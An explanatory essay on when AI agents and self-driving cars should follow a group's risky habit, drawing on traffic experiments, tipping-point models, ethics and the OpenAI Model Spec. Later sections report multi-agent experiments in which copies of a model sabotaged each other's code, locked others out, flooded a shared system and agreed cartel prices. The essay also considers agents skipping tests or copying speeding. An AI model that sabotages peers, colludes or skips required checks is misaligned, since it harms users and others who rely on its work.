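None of these experiments puts agents in the position of the motorway driver. An experiment that did so would need a risky habit that leaves every agent worse off and a safe choice that puts an agent at a disadvantage when it acts alone. For example, agents could update a shared computer program before a deadline, and each could test its changes first or skip the tests to save time. Untested changes would introduce faults that could make any agent's work fail. But if most agents skipped the tests, an agent that ran them would finish after the others had changed the program, and its own changes might no longer be compatible with it.

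Multiplying the figures in the opening road example by five gives suitable chances of failure.

| Share of agents skipping tests | Chance of failure for an agent that tests | Chance of failure for an agent that skips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 25% |
| 60% | 28% | 28% |
| 90% | 37% | 29.5% |
| 100% | 40% | 30% |

If 90% of the other agents skip their tests, an agent lowers its own risk by skipping too. But observing that it skips wouldn't show why, so the experiment would need two comparisons.

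One comparison would show the agent the same crowd but fix its chance of failure at 10% if it tests and 25% if it skips, whatever the others do. An agent that still skipped would be following the majority against its own interest. The other comparison would tell the agent that its chance of failure is 37% if it tests and 29.5% if it skips, without mentioning what the others are doing. An agent that skipped here but tested in the first comparison would be responding to the danger rather than the crowd.

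The researchers could then run whole groups for many rounds, starting some with every agent testing and others with nearly every agent skipping tests. If each group kept its initial habit, the researchers could let the agents agree to switch together, or give them a third choice, such as asking a person to extend the deadline. They should also run groups that mix several models, to avoid mistaking shared errors for imitation.

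The results would matter for training because step-by-step reasoning might not prevent bad habits, even though it reduced conformity to wrong answers. An agent that cared only about its own task, and reasoned correctly from the table, would skip its tests whenever more than 60% of the others did.

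## How many careful machines it takes to change what others do

A single agent can't change a group's habits, but a company that makes one choice for thousands of copies of an agent can change how common a habit is. If enough of a company's self-driving cars keep to the speed limit, the road may become safer on average, and other drivers may eventually be better off slowing down too.

### Average risk with a careful fleet

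In the opening road example, a slow driver's risk is 2 + 6x and a fast driver's is 5 + x, where x is the share of drivers going fast. Multiplying each risk by the share of drivers who face it gives the average risk, T:

T(x) = (1 − x)(2 + 6x) + x(5 + x) = 2 + 9x − 5x²

If everyone is fast, x is 1 and T is 6. Now suppose that a share c of the cars belongs to a fleet that always goes slow, and that everyone else stays fast. Then x is 1 − c, and the formula becomes:

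Average risk = 6 + c − 5c²

The first careful cars raise the average, as a lone slow driver does. But a slow driver benefits six times as much as a fast one when another car slows down. Careful cars therefore protect each other more as the fleet grows, which produces the −5c² term.

| Careful fleet's share | Risk in a careful car | Risk in a fast car | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 6.0 | 6.0 |
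| 10% | 7.4 | 5.9 | 6.05 |
| 20% | 6.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 30% | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.85 |
| 40% | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.25 |

If nobody else reacts, a fleet below 20% makes the road slightly more dangerous on average, and a fleet above 20% makes it safer. Above 40%, going slow is safer for everyone else too, so drivers who care only about safety slow down and the average danger falls to 2. Most of the benefit comes from this reaction, since a 40% fleet by itself lowers the average only from 6 to 5.6.

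The company's own passengers face a risk of 6 if the whole fleet goes fast and 8 − 6c if it all goes slow, so going slow is safer for them once the fleet exceeds a third of the traffic. At that size, any single car would still be safer speeding up, so separate owners would not slow down. But a company that decides for all its cars at once has a selfish reason to slow them down. Between 20% and a third of the traffic, a careful fleet makes the road safer on average but puts its own passengers at greater risk.

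All these numbers are invented, so 20% and 40% aren't targets for a real road. The example shows that a fleet can be too small to help, large enough to help, or large enough to change what others do. Whether all three cases occur depends on the two risk lines. If a fast driver's risk were 3 + 3x, the average would be 6 − c − 3c², so even the first careful car would make the road safer. But the fleet would have to exceed 67% before slowing down became safer for the others.

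If drivers would accept one extra point of risk to save time, the original fleet would need to exceed 60%, not 40%, before they slowed down.

### The smallest group that can tip the rest

The economists Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Social Reinforcement*, call a group a "tipping set" if its members, by switching, make switching the best choice for everyone else. In one of their examples, each of ten people gets 4 points for keeping the old choice. A person who switches instead gets one point for every other person who has switched. Nobody gains by switching alone, but any five people form a tipping set, because once they have switched, each of the others would get 5 points for switching too.

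The same reasoning explains the 40% on the example road. A driver among 100 fast drivers adds 2 points of risk by slowing down. Each other driver who slows down reduces that penalty by 0.05 points, so 40 of them must slow down to cancel it. The tipping set is small when going first carries a small penalty or when each switch makes the next one much more attractive.

People may also differ in how much they like the old choice. In another of Heal and Kunreuther's examples, the old choice is worth 0.91 points to person 1, 1.82 to person 2, and so on up to 9.1 for person 10. If person 10 switches first, person 1 can get 1 point by following, which beats 0.91. Person 2 can then get 2 points, which beats 1.82, and the chain continues through person 9. If person 5 goes first instead, the chain stops after person 4, because person 6 would get 5 points for switching and 5.46 for staying.

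Only person 10 can start the full chain, but they have the least reason to switch. Even after everyone else has switched, person 10 would get 9 points for switching and 9.1 for staying. Heal and Kunreuther point out that first movers may need an outside subsidy or penalty. A regulator would have to persuade only the tipping set, which could be much cheaper than persuading everyone. If each person's switch affects all the others equally, the smallest tipping set is the people whose switches have the largest effects.

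Tipping can also make things worse. In the example, person 10 can start a chain of people switching back to the old choice, which leaves the other nine worse off. Suppose everyone on the example road drives slowly, and one fleet makes up more than 60% of the traffic. If a software update made that fleet drive fast, going fast would become safer for everyone else.

### Blocking a driver or changing a habit

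A careful car can slow the driver behind it just by being in the way. If the norm has changed, drivers keep to the limit even on an open road. Removing the careful car helps to tell these apart, since a driver who was only stuck behind it will speed up again.

Blocking can be very effective where nobody can overtake. Suppose a single-lane road is 5 km long, the limit is 80 km/h and most drivers want to do 100. A car at 80 takes 45 seconds longer to cover the road than a car at 100, so every car that enters in the 45 seconds after it catches up with it before the end. If 400 cars an hour use the road, that is five cars. One careful car in every six, evenly spaced, would be enough to slow all the rest for at least part of the way.

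On a road with several lanes, the same drivers would overtake. In 2004 Ronghui Liu and James Tate of the University of Leeds simulated city traffic in which cars had speed limiters. The limiters reduced high speeds without making the average journey longer. They were more effective when there was less congestion, because congested traffic already keeps cars below the limit.

Limiters have held heavy lorries in the European Union to about 90 km/h for decades. Lorries are a large and visible minority on many motorways, but cars still pass them at 130. Car drivers probably don't treat a lorry's speed as a guide to their own, because a lorry is a different kind of vehicle. They might see a driverless taxi covered in sensors the same way. If so, even a large fleet could leave the norm unchanged.

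### One steady car on a ring road

The best-known experiments on how a machine affects the cars behind it deal with stop-and-go waves. One driver in dense traffic brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and eventually someone farther back has to stop. The jam moves backwards even though nothing is blocking the road.

Stern, Cui and colleagues studied these waves by putting 21 cars on a single-lane ring 260 metres around (*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, 2017). They told the drivers to follow the car ahead, close any gap and not overtake. The first wave appeared after 79 seconds. Software then took control of one car's speed, holding it steady unless the car got too close to the one in front. The gap ahead of the controlled car absorbed the stops and starts, so the drivers behind it didn't have to brake as much.

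The best results came at a target speed of 7.5 metres per second (27 km/h). Variation in speed across all the cars fell by 81%, and they used 43% less fuel. Hard braking fell from 8.6 to 0.1 times per car per kilometre, and traffic flow rose by 14%. When the researchers raised the target to 8 metres per second, slightly faster than the traffic could go on average, the waves returned.

At its best setting, the controlled car almost exactly matched the group's average speed but didn't copy the other cars' braking and accelerating. An agent may therefore be able to match a group's behaviour where being different is dangerous, such as in average speed, without copying the rest.

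In another run, a trained driver did the same job without the software. Average fuel use fell from 21.8 to 17.0 litres per 100 km, then rose to 21.6 after the driver went back to following normally. The improvement came from the driver's physical influence on the other cars and ended when that influence stopped. The other drivers had not picked up a new habit, though their instructions to close gaps gave them little chance to.

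### The tests near Nashville

Real motorways are less favourable to this method. The waves on the ring were about ten times as closely spaced as those on real roads, according to *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026). Motorway drivers can also change lanes.

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes a November 2022 test of one controlled Toyota during the morning rush hour on a four-lane stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Roadside cameras tracked the surrounding vehicles. As a traffic wave passed, the variance of speeds (a measure of their spread) was 52% lower among vehicles up to 400 metres behind the Toyota than among those up to 1,400 metres ahead of it.

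The effect faded beyond about 600 metres. When the researchers included every vehicle up to 1,400 metres behind the Toyota, speeds varied slightly more behind it than ahead. The comparison also covers only one wave, and traffic ahead of and behind the Toyota might have differed anyway. But the wave continued through a lane that had no controlled car, which supports the idea that the Toyota caused the effect.

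The Toyota was one of 100 cars in a larger test by the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities and carmakers. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-layer control system. A central computer combined reports from the cars with commercial traffic data that was about three minutes old, and gave the cars target speeds. Software in each car then adjusted the car's speed to the vehicle in front.

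The cars drove in loops to pass the same stretch repeatedly. Even so, Nice, Bunting and colleagues (2023) report in *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* that no more than 58 were heading towards Nashville under active control at any one time. One passed every 22 seconds on average, so they made up 2.0% to 2.7% of the traffic. The cars drove 22,752 miles over five days, but Nice and colleagues assessed only whether the equipment could run such a fleet, not how well the fleet smoothed traffic.

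Some of the cars used software that had learned to drive by trial and error, mostly in simulation (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*). In a review of earlier results, Ji and colleagues list a 12% to 16% cut in carbon dioxide emissions for the field test of this method. They caution that traffic can vary considerably with the day and time of a test, so a difference between two mornings may have little to do with the controlled cars.

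Ji and colleagues also calculated how far emissions could fall if cars drove more smoothly without leaving unrealistically large gaps. They used nine weeks of data from the same motorway to reconstruct more than 500,000 journeys, then smoothed each one without changing how long it took. When cars could fall up to 160 metres behind their original positions, passenger cars' emissions dropped by 9.8% to 14.1% on average, depending on the lane. Even with a limit of 32 metres, they dropped by 6% to 11%. These figures cover only what each car could save by driving more smoothly itself, not how much a small fleet could reduce other cars' emissions.

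Mathematical models also suggest that automated cars can smooth traffic without changing how people drive. In Herty, Puppo and Visconti's *Model of vehicle interactions with autonomous cars and its properties* (2021), human drivers follow the same rules however many cars are automated, yet traffic becomes more stable as the automated share rises. In *Model-based assessment of the impact of driver-assist vehicles using kinetic theory* (2019), Piccoli, Tosin and Zanella found that controlled cars made speeds and gaps more even but hardly changed how much traffic got through. The ring-road results for traffic flow ranged from a 14% increase to a 2.5% decrease.

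The road experiments measured braking, fuel use and speed, but not crashes. Less hard braking probably means fewer rear-end collisions. But a fleet that removes stop-and-go waves might have no effect on drivers who speed when the road is clear.

### A committed quarter

Experiments on social conventions come closer to showing how a norm changes. The sociologist Damon Centola and three colleagues tested ten online groups of 20 to 30 people for their 2018 paper, *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They showed pairs of people a picture of a face and paid them if they gave it the same name. After a group had settled on a name, the researchers added accomplices who always used a different one.

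According to *Creating Critical Mass*, a summary by Centola's research group, economic theories suggested that established conventions are very stable, while a popular model from physics predicted that a committed minority of 10% could overturn one. In the experiment, minorities below about 25% had practically no effect, but at 25% the majority could quickly adopt the new name.

People gain by switching only if more than half their partners use the new name, but a committed minority can still start a switch because each person sees only part of the group. Suppose that each person in a large group remembers the last five partners and uses whichever name most of them used. If 25% of the group is committed to the new name, there is a 10% chance that at least three of the last five partners used it. Once a tenth of the others have switched, about a third of the group is using the new name, and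 the chance rises to 20%. This continues until nearly everyone has switched. With only 10% committed, the chance starts below 1% and the new name hardly spreads.

In this simple version, the tipping point is about 17% if people remember five partners and 24% if they remember eleven, so a committed minority does not always need to be a quarter of the group. Tipping points among language models also differ with the model and the opinions involved.

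Change is also unusually easy in the naming game. One name is as good as another, so people lose nothing once everyone has switched. The accomplices had no stake in the game, whereas a careful car in fast traffic may put its passengers in more danger. Speeding drivers also save time and, unlike the game's players, aren't paid to match those around them. These differences suggest that a speeding habit would be harder to change, although a smaller share of careful cars might be enough if drivers thought the police were about to enforce the limit.

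### Drivers who cut in and pedestrians who step out

Other people may take advantage of a careful machine. Smoothing out a wave can require a gap of up to 320 metres, and Ji and colleagues warn that such a long gap leads other drivers to cut in and impatient ones to tailgate. Both happened in earlier field experiments. In the Nashville test, a close cut-in could switch off the Toyota's controller, and the Toyota's driver then had to take over and open a new gap.

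If careful cars provoke tailgating, their risk is higher than a calculation based on speed alone would give. On the example road, an extra point of risk for every slow driver would raise the share needed for tipping from 40% to 60%. The fleet would also have to be larger before it lowered the average risk.

Pedestrians could take advantage of self-driving cars more easily than of human drivers. In 2018 the transport scholar Adam Millard-Ball compared crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both want to avoid a crash. Pedestrians now usually wait because a driver might be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop. If they know that a self-driving car will always stop, they can step out whenever they like. Millard-Ball thought this could make city streets better for walking, but could also slow self-driving cars enough to put people off using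 them.

Suppose stepping into the road saves a pedestrian 10 seconds, and the pedestrian considers being hit as bad as losing 10 million seconds, or about four months. Stepping out is then worthwhile if the chance of being hit is below one in a million. A human driver in moving traffic may not be that reliable, but a very good self-driving car could be.

Charles Fox, a robotics researcher, and his colleagues concluded from a similar model in 2018 that a car that never poses any threat would have to give way every time, so it needs some credible threat to make progress. In their model, the threat is a small chance that the car won't yield and will hit the pedestrian, which no company could openly program. But the pedestrian in the example would also be put off by any penalty that was certain and worth more than 10 seconds of their time, even a harmless one. Fox and Fanta Camara later suggested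 that a car could come closer than a pedestrian likes, causing mild discomfort instead of risking injury.

Even that would meet resistance. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission found considerable concern in their 2018–19 consultation that self-driving cars might "edge through" groups of pedestrians. Sustrans, a British walking and cycling charity, wanted the cars to stop for people in the road in all circumstances. It said existing offences could deal with pedestrians who obstruct traffic, which would leave the police to deter them instead of the car.

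Pedestrians who take advantage of careful self-driving cars may not be doing any harm. They cross sooner, passengers wait longer, and nobody gets hurt if the cars always stop. But people may get used to stepping out and then do it in front of a human driver. This is most likely while both kinds of car share the streets and are hard to tell apart. A clear external sign that a car is driving itself could therefore make crossing safer, but it could also make the car easier to exploit.

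### When assistance weakens cooperation

Machines can also change how people treat each other. In 2023 Hirokazu Shirado, Shunichi Kasahara and Nicholas Christakis published an experiment in which 300 people, in pairs, drove small robotic cars by remote control. Each pair's cars approached each other on a road where one had to give way. Both people wanted to arrive quickly, and they could be fair to each other by taking turns giving way over several rounds.

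People whose cars braked automatically to avoid a collision gave way more often. When cars steered out of the way automatically instead, the pairs didn't develop the habit of taking turns, and people looked after their own interests. This continued even after the researchers switched the assistance off. Letting people send messages didn't help, because those with automatic steering rarely sent any.

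Unlike the wave on the ring road, this effect outlasted the machine that caused it, so the machine had changed people's behaviour for the worse, not just physically constrained them. Shirado and colleagues suggest that braking assistance supported people's own decisions, while steering assistance replaced them. If a car swerves by itself, the other person has no favour from its driver to return. The experiment used small robots and pairs of strangers, so the effect on real roads could be much weaker. But it shows that a machine can prevent a collision while weakening a habit that helps people avoid later ones.

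### How large today's fleets are

Fully self-driving cars are still far too rare to change how people drive across a whole country. Waymo's crash record covers about 270 million driverless miles over several years, or about 0.01% of what Americans drive in a single year.

The 2.9 million Teslas in the US regulator's investigation are a much larger group, about 1% of the country's roughly 290 million registered vehicles. But they aren't a careful fleet, because their drivers can choose to exceed the limit. New cars in the European Union have had to include speed assistance since July 2024, but drivers can override it or turn it off, so nearly every car there could eventually have the technology without traffic slowing down.

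The effect depends on the share of careful cars on a particular road, which can be much higher than the national figure where a taxi company concentrates its cars. But even the Nashville researchers, who drove in loops to raise their share, put only about 160 controlled cars an hour among 6,000 to 8,000 vehicles. Reaching 20% of that traffic would take 1,200 to 1,600 careful cars an hour, or one every two to three seconds.

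## Arguments for matching the group and for holding a safer standard

Few makers of AI agents run enough of them to change how everyone else behaves, so most have to decide how an agent should act while others keep taking the risk. One argument for matching the group is that the agent should protect the person it works for. A passenger in a self-driving taxi on a fast motorway is in danger now, and didn't hire the taxi to help reform other people's driving.

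Thomas Hobbes made a general version of this argument in *Leviathan*. He thought that people need not follow moral rules that nobody else follows if following them would bring "certain ruin". The ethicist Ronald Green quotes him in *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* (1991), which proposes five conditions for answering that question. Under the first, unavoidable harm to the person who refuses can help justify joining in. Green adds that someone responsible for others may even be required to join in if refusing might harm those people. A taxi company, for example, is responsible for its passengers, and a fund manager for clients' savings.

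The passenger's claim supports matching only if matching is "unavoidable", meaning that it makes the passenger safer than any other option would. On most motorways, the car can take a slower lane instead. Even on the example road, a driver who slows down alone goes from a risk of 6 to 8, which is far from certain disaster. People outside the car also have a claim to safety, and they get no benefit from the trip.

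### A car that does what everyone else does

Predictability is another reason to match. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, proposed a rule for self-driving cars: "if everyone else is doing it, then our car should do it too". They explicitly included speeding. Their car picks the plan with the highest score:

Score = ordinary driving score − β × (difference from the other cars' average ÷ variance among the other cars)

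The car adds up the last term for several features, such as speed and direction, and β sets how much copying counts. Dividing by the variance makes the car copy a feature more strongly the more the others agree on it. If they all go at the same speed but in different directions, the car copies only the speed.

In simulations, the car swerved around a stalled vehicle it couldn't detect because the cars ahead had swerved. It moved aside for an ambulance, although it had no rule for doing so, and it sped up when the other cars were over the speed limit. It also followed three cars off the motorway at an exit that wasn't on its route.

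The reasons for copying the swerve and the speeding are different, because only the swerve revealed something about the road, a danger that was there regardless of what the other cars did. The simulation also didn't measure whether speeding up made a crash less likely.

Landolfi and Dragan then showed people videos of the copying car and of one that didn't copy. In a version without the stalled vehicle, 83% preferred to ride in the copying car and 91% preferred to share the road with it. Some called it "predictable" and "considerate". Participants also rated it safer, although neither car crashed in those videos. The statistics suggest there were only about 12 participants, and their ratings are evidence only of how safe the car seemed.

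The rule also weights copying by how closely the other drivers agree, not by how safe their speed is. Suppose the limit is 110 km/h, the traffic does 130, and the car's penalty for deviating from each speed grows with the square of the difference. If the two penalties have equal weight, the car does 120. If the variance in the other drivers' speeds falls to a quarter, copying counts four times as much and the car does 126. So the more uniformly people break the limit, the further the car goes over it. If many of the surrounding cars ran the same software, they might agree mainly because they were copying each other.

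A car can also be predictable at the speed limit if it holds a steady speed and signals early. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) warns that it may be hard for machines to share the road with people if their software enforces every rule without exception. This concern supports crossing a painted line to pass a parked truck more than it supports speeding.

The law can also limit how slowly a car may go. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) quotes a German rule against driving so slowly, "without good reason", that it impedes traffic. In the paper's coded version of the rule, a car impedes traffic if it drives too far below the average speed of the vehicles around it. If "too far" meant 15 km/h, a car obeying a 110 km/h speed limit among cars going 130 would break the rule. A programmer could avoid this conflict by using the speed limit instead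 of the average whenever the traffic is speeding.

### One decision for every copy

A single driver who slows down makes other people only slightly safer. Green quotes the philosopher Kurt Baier, who argued that if other people will cause the bad consequences anyway, "there is no reason why I should make a sacrifice". The calculations for a lone driver on the example road support Baier, because slowing down raises the driver's own risk by more than it lowers everyone else's.

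But a carmaker decides for every car it builds. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* (2018) that "Algorithms become policy." The carmaker should therefore compare a road where all its cars match the traffic with one where none of them do. It can't just multiply the effect of one car by the size of the fleet, because careful cars also protect each other.

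This argument doesn't always favour the careful choice. On the example road, one careful fleet making up 10% of the traffic raises the average risk slightly, while three such fleets would lower it. If each of three makers considers only its own cars, all three may decide to speed, although the road would be safer if none of them did. A common standard would solve this problem better than asking each maker to be conscientious.

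Copies of a model also share their mistakes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments in which agents running on the same model made the same choice. When 30 of them started work on a game together, 18 gave their separate versions of the code the same name. That was harmless, but in another experiment, agents that had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity flooded it with programs that asked for a turn 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Asking more often may well help one agent get ahead, but it can't help all of them.

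The agents may also be wrong about what is safe. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and these unshared facts together favoured the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. So a group can settle on a bad choice even when its members have the evidence against it between them.

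### Learning from people who speed

Makers often train driving software on recordings of human drivers, who break rules. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) measured how far drivers depart from the rules on speed and safe distance, and found that they often broke the speed limit. It concludes that self-driving cars need this information to drive more flexibly and more like humans. They do need it to predict what other cars will do, because software that assumes everyone obeys the limit will misjudge gaps when changing lanes. But predicting that other drivers will speed doesn't mean the car should speed too.

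Machines that copy a group's risky habit can help keep it going. Suppose that traffic averages 130 km/h at first, that human drivers each year go 2 km/h faster than the previous year's average, and that a fifth of all cars drive themselves. If the self-driving cars copy the previous year's average, traffic speeds up by 1.6 km/h a year and reaches 146 after ten years. If they always do 110, the average gradually falls to 118. These figures assume that people respond to the speed of all traffic, including the self-driving cars. If people responded only to other human drivers, the cars doing 110 wouldn't slow them down.

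Copying can also delay an improvement. If speed cameras slowed every human driver to 110 within a year, cars trained on the previous year's traffic would still drive at 130.

Makers can push each other's speeds up in the same way. If one maker lets its cars drive 5 km/h over the limit because other cars do, its cars become part of the traffic that the next maker measures. A fixed cap like Google's old 10 mph allowance stops this drift, as long as competition doesn't lead makers to raise it.

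### Being replaced by something worse

A careful agent can't protect anyone once its owner switches it off. Templeton gives the example of impatient car owners who would turn off a slow self-driving system and drive themselves at 75 mph. Green's fifth condition covers cases like this, in which refusing to take part would bring serious and unavoidable harm to others. He accepts the logic, but his own example is far graver. Leaders of Jewish councils under German occupation often argued that their cooperation prevented even worse suffering, and they usually turned out to be wrong about the facts.

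The argument therefore needs evidence about how many users would leave and what they would use instead. Waymo's taxis still attract passengers although they generally keep to the speed limit. A company that is losing users can first remove caution that protects nobody, such as needless hesitation at junctions. The risk of losing users may be greater for software agents, because a team can replace one in minutes.

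### Whose standard is it?

Even a careful company may have no right to decide how other people should live. The Model Spec is OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that it doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Himmelreich similarly thinks that hard questions about traffic "require a city or society to agree on answers".

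A public authority has already answered the question for speed limits, though, and a maker whose cars obey the limit is following that answer. If its cars speed, the maker is substituting its own standard, which the pedestrians they endanger didn't choose either. The objection is stronger where no public rule exists, such as for how thoroughly a software team should test its work.

An agent can also hold a safer standard without enforcing it on others, just as a driver can do 110 in the slow lane, where others are free to pass, without moving into the fast lane to hold them back.

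### What OpenAI's guidance means for agents in groups

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product, then those from the user. Tool output, such as a web page or another program's reply, has no authority unless a higher-ranked source grants it. So if another agent's message that "everyone is skipping the tests" reaches a model as tool output, the model should treat it as information, not permission. The information may still matter, because it can reveal that the shared code is unreliable.

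The Model Spec also requires an agent, and any agents it delegates work to, to stay within the scope agreed with the user, even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. If a wider scope would give much better results, the agent should ask the user to widen it. So if a user requires full tests, the agent can't drop them even if its colleagues have, but it can report that the requirement is causing delays, and the user can then relax it.

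Other rules protect people outside the conversation. Agents should prefer actions that disrupt users and non-users as little as possible and are easy to reverse. Some of the rules that users can't override forbid conduct that would break the law or directly injure people. But a model must not take on "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality" as a goal of its own. It can refuse to copy a bad habit without trying to police the other agents. (OpenAI has revised the document since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an update in August 2026, mainly about teenagers, unsupported premises, and clarity about what a model can do.)

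Written guidance won't be enough if models don't apply it. Anthropic concluded that all the models it tested understood in the abstract that "consensus is not necessarily evidence", but weren't disposed to act on this unless prompted.

### Options between the two

An agent can often avoid the choice. A taxi can take a slower road, an investor can leave a stock alone, and a programmer can work on files that nobody else is changing. If an agent can't avoid the situation, it can still reduce risk in other ways, such as leaving a longer gap so that it seldom has to brake hard. It can also copy only part of the group's behaviour, as the steady car on the ring road did.

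Warning others is easy. A car can signal early, and an agent can label a piece of work as untested. Referring the choice to a person works only if there is time to decide. A passenger can't usefully choose a speed halfway down a slip road, but can choose a slower route when booking. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) points out that every strategy proposed for mixing machines with human road users compromises values such as safety, democracy or accountability to some extent. It interprets these compromises as a lack of meaningful human control.

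Agents can sometimes arrange to switch to safer behaviour together. Anthropic gave three copies of a model control of the same program and, without telling them about each other, asked each to rewrite it in a different programming language. The copies assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other's work. Yet 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy locked the others out and then relented. In many successful runs across the models, the agents removed their malicious code and asked a person to step in. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled.

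The ability to make a truce can also help agents form a cartel. When Anthropic gave competing sellers a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. A group that arranges its own switch to safer behaviour therefore needs someone outside it to check whom the agreement would harm.

### Four tests

Four questions help to decide a particular case:

1. Does matching really lower the agent's own risk, or does it only save time or embarrassment?
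2. Who bears the cost, and have they accepted it?
3. What share of the group will the decision cover, counting every copy and any other makers likely to do the same?
4. Is there a third option that is safer than both matching and standing out?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the agent should normally take that option. If not, matching is easiest to defend when the benefit is real, the people it puts at risk have agreed to it, and the fleet is too small for its restraint to help anyone.

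For a robotaxi on a fast motorway, the safety benefit of speeding with the traffic is doubtful, since the studies found little sign of extra risk for cars slightly slower than the rest. Other road users would also share any added risk from its speeding without having agreed to it. The fleet is too small to change the speed of the traffic, which weakens the case for restraint, but the slow lane is usually available. The car should therefore keep to the limit, stay out of the faster lanes and leave a long gap. If crash records from a particular motorway showed that cars driven this way were in more danger than those that kept up, the company could use other roads until the authorities changed the limit or enforced it.

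The case is different for a trading agent in a bubble, because matching the market may protect the firm while its clients bear the loss when prices fall. One fund is too small to stop a bubble, though many funds using the same model might not be. The agent can hold less of the rising stocks than the market does without staying out completely. Suppose technology stocks make up 20% of the market, rise by 60% and then halve, while everything else stays flat. A fund that started with 100 and copied the market would go up to 112 and end at 96. One that put only 10% into technology would go up to 106 and end at 98. At the peak it would be 6 points behind, which clients may tolerate if the firm has warned them. If the clients knowingly asked for a fund that tracks the market, the agent should match it, because they have accepted the risk.

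### A coding agent among colleagues who skip tests

Programmers who share code usually work on separate copies and then merge their changes into the main version. Suppose an agent's full tests take 40 minutes. Its colleagues skip theirs, so they merge quickly, and on average 1.5 of their changes an hour clash with the agent's work. If at least one clashing change arrives during the tests, the agent has to adapt its own change and start the tests again. With clashes arriving at random, the chance of this is:

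Chance of a conflict = 1 − e^(−rt)

Here r is the number of clashing changes per hour, t is the length of the tests in hours, and e is about 2.718. With r at 1.5 and t at two-thirds of an hour, the chance that an attempt meets a conflict is 63%. In two hours, the agent can run its tests three times, and the chance that all three attempts meet a conflict is 0.63³, or 25%. If the colleagues tested too and therefore merged a third as often, that chance would be 2%.

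Suppose also that an untested change has a 10% chance of containing a serious fault, that full tests catch every such fault, and that missing the deadline counts as failure.

| What the agent does | Chance of failure if colleagues skip tests | Chance of failure if colleagues test |
|---|---|---|
| Runs full tests in 40 minutes | 25% | 2% |
| Skips the tests | 10% | 10% |
| Runs full tests in 10 minutes on more machines | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

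The first two rows have the same structure as the motorway example, since the agent is safer doing what the others do, whether they test or skip testing. This benefit depends on the deadline. Without one, conflicts would only delay the agent, and skipping tests would save time but lead to more faults.

Much of the harm from those faults falls on the people who use the software, who usually don't know which tests the agent ran. The table also leaves out faults in the colleagues' changes, which could break the agent's work whatever the agent does.

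A single fleet may make up a much larger share of the group than it would on a motorway. If one company runs 80 agents on a project with the same instructions, each agent works mostly with copies of itself. The company can set the shared system to reject any change that hasn't passed the tests, without waiting for the norm to shift. This moves the whole group from the left-hand column to the right-hand one.

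The last row shows a third option, which the agent may be able to use alone. Using more machines costs money, but it shortens the tests and so leaves less time for conflicts. The agent could also work where nobody else is making changes. In Anthropic's experiments on building a game, groups of 80 agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively in 12 hours but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Newer models, such as Opus 4.8, merged most of theirs, mainly by keeping to their own files, which avoided conflicts but left little collaboration. Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their changes. Anthropic didn't compare agents that tested their work with agents that didn't, so these results show only that agents can reduce conflicts in ways other than skipping tests.

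If none of these options is available, the agent should tell the person in charge that full tests will probably miss the deadline. That person can extend the deadline, require everyone to test, or accept the risk of an untested change. Accepting the risk is reasonable for an internal tool that the team can restore in a minute, but much less so for software that handles payments. If the agent does merge without full tests, it should record which ones it skipped so that its colleagues don't assume the change was fully tested.
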